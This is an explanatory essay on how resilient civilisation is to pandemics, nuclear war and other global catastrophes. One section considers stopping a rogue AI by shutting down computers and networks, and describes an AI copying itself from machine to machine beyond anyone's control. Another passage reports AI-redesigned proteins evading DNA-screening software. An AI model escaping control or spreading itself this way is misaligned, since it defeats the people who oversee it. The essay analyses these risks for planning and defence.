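# How resilient civilisation is to global catastrophe, and whether the internet could be shut down to stop a rogue AI

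## What resilience to a global catastrophe means

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide. The usual examples are a severe pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption, and researchers now add accidents and attacks involving new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Civilisation's resilience to such events is its capacity to survive them and recover. AI also raises the question of whether governments and companies could switch off enough of the world's computers and networks to stop a system that no one could control, and whether societies that depend on those networks could cope with the outage.

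Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events big enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It reserves the term existential risk for human extinction, but researchers mostly use that term more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, so a collapse with no recovery would count even if some people survived. Greaves gives another reason not to define the term by extinction alone in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

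On the wider definition, a global catastrophe differs from an existential one in that humanity can recover from it. A conventional world war would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

### Three layers of defence

Most harmful processes pose essentially no threat to humanity's survival. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) attribute this to three layers of defence that a process must get through to cause extinction. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. For a pandemic, laboratory safety rules are a form of prevention, quarantine is a form of response, and remote islands and stored food provide resilience.

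Disaster planners often use "resilience" more broadly. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction uses it for any community's ability to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from a hazard, which includes much of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count as response. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because a country can be good at response and bad at resilience, or the reverse. A country with excellent disease surveillance but only three days of food in its shops would be an example of the first.

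Resilience also varies by place and by hazard. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional vulnerability, found no place that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation with other countries. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation all helped, but many of these advantages conflict with each other. For example, isolation makes it harder for a virus to reach an island, but also makes it harder to import spare parts.

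Because a hazard has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, the probability of extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors who never recover enough to last.

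Suppose that for some hazard, over some century, c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%. The chance of a global catastrophe is 10% × 50%, or 5%, and the chance of extinction is 20% of that, or 1%. Halving any one of the three figures halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which layer's failure rate they can halve most easily. Comparing equal cuts in percentage points would mislead planners, because taking five points off c lowers the chance of extinction to 0.5%, while taking five points off g lowers it only to 0.9%.

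Sometimes a layer has almost no chance of working. For example, people can do little to keep the damage local after a large asteroid strikes, so money does more good in deflecting asteroids or securing food. But when every layer has a decent chance of working, spending on each has diminishing returns, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

### When one shock weakens several layers

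The multiplication is easy to misuse because g is how often response fails *given that* prevention has failed, and whatever broke prevention may have damaged the response too. Engineers call multiple failures due to a shared cause common-cause failures (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). Suppose two backup pumps each have a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten comes from something that hits both, such as a flood in the pump room, they fail together about one time in 1,000, and adding a third pump in the same room barely helps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at commercial nuclear plants.

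The same thing can happen to the defences of a whole civilisation. Suppose that the world spends a fifth of its time in a bad state, perhaps a great-power war that stops governments from cooperating and runs down their stocks, and that every layer is weaker during those years. With invented figures:

| Conditions | Share of the time | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Extinction |
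|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 5% | 40% | 10% | 0.2% |
| During the shock | 20% | 30% | 90% | 60% | 16.2% |
| Average over time | | 10% | 50% | 20% | 3.4% |

An analyst who measured each layer separately would find the same averages as before (10%, 50% and 20%) and calculate a 1% chance of extinction. The true figure is 3.4%, and about 95% of that risk comes from the bad years. The formula still holds if the analyst uses the right conditional figures. Most catastrophes start in the bad years, so response fails in 70% of all catastrophes, and resilience fails in about 49% of those that become global.

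Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions of this kind risk factors. A regional war may not threaten human extinction but may still hinder the cooperation on which many defences rely. Growing specialisation and interdependence between countries may slowly weaken resilience without any conspicuous event. Two disasters in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. The paper's historical example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport, so planes had to taxi on the runway that others were using for take-off.

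### What past survival tells us

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, but this may be weaker evidence that the species is hard to kill than it looks, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make this point about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a numerical example of the effect, in which a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50 of them, while the other 500 would have no eruption. People would remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, would show traces of an eruption. Survivors who took that frequency as the probability of an eruption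 would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and the error would be larger for a deadlier event.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Someone who already knew that the true chance of an eruption was 50% per period should expect to find few eruptions in the record, but a geologist has to estimate the chance from the record. The geologist also knows that life survived a long run of periods. On the figures above, the chance of surviving any one period is 55%, and the chance of surviving ten in a row is about 1 in 400. If eruptions came in only one period in eleven, the chance of surviving ten would be about 43%. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the high rate. Thomas argues that over a long record this evidence cancels out the tendency of survivors to see few eruptions, so the observed frequency is a fair guide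 to the true chance.

The disagreement is over whether it matters that the geologist could not have seen a different record. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety and would have lived to see a fatal eruption. The Martian would estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way, and an Earthling with the same record has no reason to estimate it differently. The argument assumes that ordinary reasoning about chances need not account for how many observers each outcome would produce, and Thomas expects this premise to stay controversial. The argument still seems right for old natural hazards, and survivorship matters much less anyway for disasters that most of humanity would survive.

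Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have already survived to set an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be roughly one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower, and they think it likely to be below 1 in 87,000. To test for survivorship bias, they also modelled how long a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, the bias changed the bound by less than a factor of two. The bound failed only when the time needed was long and nearly fixed, which they consider implausible.

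None of this applies to hazards that earlier humans never faced, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no such guarantee for nuclear or biological warfare. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If those weapons carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving this long, so our survival does not rule out even a risk that large. For AI systems that act on their own, the record is only a few years long. Such short records leave the risks very uncertain, but they are not evidence that the risks are high. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, similarly concludes that extinction from natural threats is extremely unlikely, that there is far greater uncertainty about human-made threats, and that it is unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly kill everyone.

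### AI models and the internet's parts

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that developers produce by training. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies afterwards. An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps. Software around the model carries out each action it selects, such as running code or using an account, and returns the result so that the model can select the next action.

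Large models mostly run in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers, usually with their own backup power. A data centre can keep computing without an outside connection, so cutting the network isolates a model, but stopping it means shutting down the machines or their power supply.

Nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks, or autonomous systems, belonging to telephone companies, universities, cloud firms and many others. Suppose someone in Nairobi opens a page on a server in Frankfurt:

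- The reader's computer looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses.
- The reader's internet provider sends the request towards that address. It knows which way to send it because neighbouring networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If one route disappears, the networks look for another.
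- The request crosses from one network to the next, often at an internet exchange point, a site where many networks connect and pass traffic to each other.
- Somewhere on the way it travels through an undersea cable. Such cables carry nearly all traffic between continents.

Each part has different owners, and interrupting one leaves the others working. Removing a name from the DNS, for instance, does not affect a program that already has the numerical address.

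### The steps of a shutdown

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue AI is the system responsible. To stop one by shutting down computers or networks, people would have to get through six steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong and that an AI is behind it.
2. Agree, across companies and governments, that the threat justifies drastic action.
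3. Order the shutdown, which takes someone with the authority to do so.
4. Carry it out, in enough places and quickly enough to matter.
5. Survive the outage, with hospitals, payments, food deliveries and power grids short of the networks they normally use.
6. Restart without setting the same AI running again.

A shutdown works only if every step succeeds, whereas any one of the three layers is enough to prevent extinction if it works. If each step had a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones had worked, the whole sequence would succeed only about 53% of the time.

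An AI that spread from machine to machine would be what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a cascading risk, which grows in many moderate stages, as an epidemic does. Cascades leave time to respond, but the early days matter most. If the number of copies doubled daily, a ten-day argument over the second step would multiply it by about a thousand. For cascading risks in general, they recommend early detection, standing response teams with plans ready to execute, and responses that the disaster itself cannot disable. For example, they warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. A network shutdown could repeat that mistake on a larger scale, because the engineers carrying out step four would cut the connections that they and everyone else would normally use for steps five and six. Officials who doubted that they could restart the networks would also have good reason to hesitate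 at step three.

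## Detecting and containing a pandemic

COVID-19 is the most recent and best-documented full test of the world's defences against a global disaster. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from the disease between 2020 and 2023, but many countries did not record most of their COVID-19 deaths. Statisticians therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over the same four years, or nearly 0.3% of humanity. Prevention and response both failed, but COVID-19 was far too mild to show whether humanity could survive a much worse disease.

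Some places had far fewer deaths than others during the COVID-19 pandemic, relative to their populations. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* gives Bulgaria the highest excess death rate for 2020 and 2021, at 521 per 100,000 people. Japan, New Zealand, Taiwan and four other places had fewer deaths than past trends would predict. Age and geography explain part of that gap, but the actions of governments and the public probably explain a good deal of it too.

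### How quickly an outbreak grows

Suppose each infected person infects two others about five days later. New infections then double every five days. After 100 days, or 20 doublings, an outbreak of 100 people would grow about a millionfold, to about 100 million. Real outbreaks slow down before then, because people take precautions or become immune. But COVID-19 initially spread about this fast. Confirmed cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January 2020 to about 37,000 on 11 March, a doubling every 4.8 days, although wider testing accounts for part of the rise.

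Modest changes in the doubling time make an enormous difference:

| Infections double every | Growth in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 5 days | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 7 days | about 20,000-fold |
| 10 days | about 1,000-fold |
| 20 days | 32-fold |

An outbreak stops growing once the average infected person infects no more than one other. In this example, that means blocking half of all transmission, which several measures can do together. Three measures that each independently block a fifth of transmission would leave 51% of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so together they block almost enough.

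### From the first patients to the alarm

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs the first weeks of the pandemic day by day. Surveillance worked fairly well. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. The city's health commission alerted hospitals on 30 December. By 31 December, WHO had heard about the outbreak through three separate routes, two of which began with a news story about the alert. WHO notified all governments on 5 January, and the virus's genome became public on 11 January.

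The longer delays came between learning of the outbreak and acting on it. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January. WHO's emergency committee met two days later and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, so the Director-General did not declare one until 30 January. The Panel thinks WHO could have told countries earlier to assume human-to-human transmission, given what scientists already knew about respiratory infections.

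Most governments then did little until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after declaring the emergency. With a five-day doubling time, an outbreak grows almost 300-fold in 41 days. Governments were slow partly because many did not understand that the January declaration was already WHO's highest alert. The word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the rules. The Panel also found that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the severity of the disease was uncertain.

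### Borders, contact tracing, equipment and tests

Border controls mainly delay an outbreak. If a country keeps out 80% of infected travellers, its own outbreak starts with a fifth as many infections, which delays it by 2.3 doublings, or about 12 days at COVID-19's early growth rate. Keeping out 99% would delay it by about 33 days. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) estimated that the quarantine of Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because the virus had already reached other cities. Travel restrictions had a larger effect abroad, where they cut imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February.

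Countries such as New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam used the early weeks to find cases, trace their contacts and isolate them. The Independent Panel found that contact tracing worked well where countries started early and applied it strictly, but that late starters often gave up. An early start matters because the workload grows with the number of new cases. At 100 new cases a day and ten contacts per case, tracers have to find 1,000 people a day. If cases double every five days, tracers have to find 32,000 people a day 25 days later. COVID-19 was also harder to trace than SARS, a related disease that health authorities contained in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. People with SARS mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often did so before they had any symptoms.

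Protective equipment ran short almost at once. In early February 2020 WHO warned of delays of four to six months for masks and protective suits, and by March factories could not meet an estimated 40% of the need. Countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the 2009 influenza pandemic. By April, 75 countries had put export controls on medical supplies. This was understandable for each country, but it made the shortage worse for everyone who relied on imports.

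Chinese scientists had a working laboratory test by 10 January, but countries at first tested only people who had both symptoms and a recent trip, which hid local spread. Testing never caught up in much of the world. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that countries had reported only about 5% of all infections by the end of 2021. The share was 28% in high-income countries and 0.45% in sub-Saharan Africa.

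### Vaccines and essential workers

British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome became public. No earlier vaccine against a new disease had been developed nearly as fast. Moderna had given a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March, 65 days after the genome's release. Designing a vaccine therefore took weeks, while testing it and preparing to manufacture it took most of the year. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 43,000 people, and the researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID-19 before they could compare the vaccine with a placebo. Of the 170 people who had fallen ill by the final analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine.

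*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. But by the end of 2021, when more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Excess deaths peaked in 2021, when effective vaccines already existed, so slow and unequal supply must have led to a great many deaths.

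Meanwhile some people had to keep going to work. WHO estimates that about 115,000 health and care workers died of COVID-19 between January 2020 and May 2021. The health systems that coped best hired new staff, brought back retirees and moved people between jobs quickly. When the Omicron variant infected huge numbers of people in December 2021, US health officials cut the recommended isolation period from ten days to five, partly because so many workers were absent. A much deadlier disease would be harder to manage this way, because workers who feared for their families might reasonably refuse to come in. Power, water and food supplies could then fail.

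### What the preparedness rankings measured

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and wider political risks. The United States ranked first and New Zealand 35th.

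The pandemic seemed to refute the index within months. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their COVID-19 deaths. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have had a clearly negative one, with fewer deaths in countries that scored higher. The Independent Panel also concluded that the index and similar measures had not predicted how well countries would do.

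Defenders of the index reply that the early comparisons were unfair. Countries with good surveillance count more of their deaths, so they look worse. High-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9%. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, 2023) tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths instead of reported ones, and divided each country's total by the number expected if its people had died at the American rate for their age. The correlation between index scores and deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it.

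The correlation of −0.39 is in the expected direction, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The finding did not hold when the team replaced its main mortality estimates with those from WHO and *The Economist*. Many countries lack complete death records, so all of these estimates depend partly on statistical models, and the conclusion about the index depends on which model is right. The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out well after the pandemic had begun, and some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

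The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores tended to have more deaths early on (a correlation of 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55). The early correlation may reflect which countries the virus reached first more than how prepared they were.

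Even if the index did predict deaths, the reasons may have little to do with pandemic planning. In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the indicator for effective government had a correlation of −0.60, much stronger than the index as a whole. The correlation was only −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was much weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. They conclude that the index is better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting deaths among similar countries.

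The income question is still open, because the 2023 analysis found an effect after adjusting for income per person. But on balance, the index seems to have measured competent and well-funded government more than readiness for a pandemic. It did contain some of the right information, since the United States came top overall but scored zero for public confidence in government.

### A vaccine in 100 days

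In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being identified. Developers would prepare prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that seems likely to cause a pandemic, then adapt the one closest to the new virus. Trial sites, regulators and factories would also have to be ready in advance, because trials, approval and manufacturing took up most of the 326 days needed to produce the first COVID-19 vaccine. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated that meeting the goal for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination.

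A vaccine authorised in 100 days cannot contain an outbreak that doubles every five days. The outbreak would grow about a million-fold before authorisation, and people would still have to wait for doses. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, it would grow only 32-fold in those 100 days, but about 80,000-fold in the 326 days that the first Covid-19 vaccine took. A fast vaccine helps most in countries that have already slowed the disease, and the measures that slow it are much easier to bear if a vaccine will arrive in three months.

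The goal is still some way off. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat believes it is not possible in many regions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. The Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks progress on tests and treatments as well as vaccines. The Secretariat also reports that shrinking research budgets and the closure of major American programmes have disrupted work on all three. In August 2025, for example, the US government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use mRNA, which is among the quickest vaccine technologies to adapt to a new virus.

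### International rules in late 2026

Since COVID-19, governments have improved the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. They agreed the amendments in 2024, and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the alarm that many governments ignored in 2020. The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, rejected the amendments and left the agency in January 2026.

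WHO's member states also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the proposed deal, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their output as they produced it, at least half of that as a donation.

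Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), now aim to finish by May 2027. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described disputes in September over which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said countries had made considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

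A finished annex would help with unequal supply, one of the worst failures of 2021, but would do less about governments that delay acting on a warning. It also wouldn't bind the United States, home of Pfizer and Moderna, unless the country changed its position. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

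In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries. In a later international emergency, mpox vaccines took almost two years, even though they existed before the outbreak began. The board, whose mandate ends this year, wants a permanent independent body to monitor pandemic risk.

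### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Most of these defences assume a natural outbreak, which usually starts in one place and involves a relative of a known pathogen. Attackers could instead release a pathogen in several cities, leaving response teams with no single outbreak to contain, and they could choose or alter it so that existing vaccines and drugs would not work.

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two especially dangerous cases. A "wildfire" pandemic would spread so fast and kill so many people that essential workers stayed at home and society stopped functioning. A "stealth" pandemic would involve a disease with a long silent period, which would infect much of the world before anyone noticed. HIV is a natural example of slow, silent spread, having circulated for decades before doctors first described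 AIDS in 1981. Faster vaccines would do little to help if a wildfire pandemic did its damage before they were ready, or if a stealth pandemic did its damage before it was detected.

Biological attacks are difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and it turned to nerve gas. An attacker would also find it hard to keep a contagious disease away from their own side. These are good reasons to think such attacks will be rare, but weaker reasons to think none will ever succeed, especially as biotechnology gets cheaper.

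Mirror bacteria are a more speculative danger. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same hand for each basic type, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so many immune defences might not work on it. The viruses and predators that normally limit bacterial numbers might not be able to infect or eat it either.

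In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. It could persist in soil and water, so isolating patients would not contain it, and vaccinating people would not protect crops. The group thought that building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. Much of the argument rests on inference, since testing it directly would require making the organism, but it makes sense to act on inference here. Deciding how much related research to restrict is harder, because individual mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs and pose no such danger.

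### Defences that do not depend on the pathogen

Prevention deserves more weight for mirror bacteria and engineered viruses than for natural disease, because nobody can stop every animal virus from reaching a person. One of the cheapest measures is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many of the companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Much of this screening is voluntary, so careful companies bear a cost that careless ones avoid, and a malicious buyer needs to find only one supplier that does not check. A legal requirement in the main producing countries would fix much of this, but screening would still do nothing about natural outbreaks or pathogens that a laboratory already holds.

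AI could make both attack and defence easier. The main concern is that AI models could give expert help to people who lack the training to make a biological weapon. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule this out, and models have improved greatly since. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past DNA-screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI can also help to monitor outbreaks and design vaccines, but vaccine design took only weeks in 2020, so AI would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make vaccines available much sooner.

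Sequencing wastewater could reveal a new disease sooner. Infected people often shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers even if they don't feel ill, and a laboratory that sequences everything in a sample does not need to know in advance which pathogen to look for. However, the signal is faint. If one genetic fragment in 100 million comes from the new virus, reading a billion fragments turns up only about ten of them. If cases double every five days, a system that detected an outbreak when one person in 1,000 had caught the disease, instead of one in 100, would give 17 days' more warning. For a stealth pandemic, the gain could be years. Better detection would not prevent delays after the alarm, which lost the world more time in early 2020 than delays before it.

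Stockpiled respirators would help even if the warning came late. A well-fitting respirator should cut the amount of airborne material that a trained wearer inhales at least tenfold, whatever the pathogen. Reusable ones, with a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, can last for years, so a country could store one for every worker in power, water, food and health care. Stockpiling them seems to merit high priority, because it directly addresses the danger that essential workers will stay at home, and because the shortages of 2020 showed how poorly countries do when they all try to buy protection at once. Governments would have to replace old stock and test how well the respirators fit between pandemics, which they failed to do after 2009.

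Far-ultraviolet light could protect people who are not wearing protective equipment. Lamps at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres inactivate microbes in the air, and the outer layers of skin and eyes absorb most of the light before it reaches living cells it could harm. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a test room and found that the lamps cut the airborne level by 98%. This was equivalent to replacing the room's air 184 times an hour, compared with a handful of times in ordinary buildings. The lamps also produce some ozone, which is harmful indoors without enough ventilation, and we cannot tell from a chamber test how many infections they would prevent among people who also meet at home and outdoors. The lamps would have to be installed before an outbreak to do much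 good against one that doubles every five days.

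## Keeping nuclear war from starting or spreading

Governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19 in early 2020, and many wasted them. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. But only people can start a nuclear war, deliberately or by mistake, so prevention can do more against it than against natural disease.

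Nine countries have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were available for use. Russia had about 4,400 of these and the United States about 3,700, followed by China (620), France (290), the United Kingdom (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than new ones enter service.

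### What deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. For it to work, enough weapons have to survive a first strike. Putting them on submarines helps, because submarines are very hard to find. The enemy also has to believe that someone would use the surviving weapons, and its leaders have to be in control of their forces and care about the consequences.

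Missiles that carry several warheads make deterrence less stable. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all 100 silos would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has, so a first strike makes no sense. With ten warheads per missile, it would take only 20 missiles. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or at least to fire before the other side's warheads land.

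Nuclear weapons have not stopped smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, even though Israel and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most significant conflict in decades. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional, but Kristensen and Korda are seriously concerned that any future clash could escalate rapidly and unexpectedly.

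Many missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack may be unable to tell which is coming. The Oreshnik, which Russia has fired at Ukraine with conventional warheads, is one such missile. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and other governments may conclude that they would be safer with some.

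### Arms control after New START

Arms control can limit how many weapons each side has and reduce the incentive to strike first. It requires that rivals prefer limits to an arms race and can check each other's compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, but the US government still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

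New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, and President Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. But neither side can now inspect the other's forces, and military planners tend to assume the worst when they can't check a rival's numbers.

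American critics of New START reasonably complained that it did not cover China or Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argues that the United States would be right to add warheads to its existing missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's arsenal, expects the United States to do so (in Russian Forces' *Life after New START*), but doubts that Russia needs more warheads.

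China has more than doubled its warheads since 2019, when it had about 290, and has built some 320 missile silos since 2020. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some American officials think China wants to match the United States. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese-language sources that China's leaders mainly want a force that could survive an American first strike and get past American missile defences. The new silos fit either explanation. Either way, China is building the means to launch on warning, so a third major power may soon have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

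On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no limits on weapons and no specific measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Encouragingly, President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, and as of December no arms control negotiations were under way (Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)).

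### Early warning and two false alarms

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. Ground radars detect the missile minutes later, once it rises above the horizon. Using both makes false alarms less likely, because something that causes a false reading in one often does not affect the other.

How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on what else is happening. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 1,000 per day, the same alarm would be about as likely to be real as false. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.

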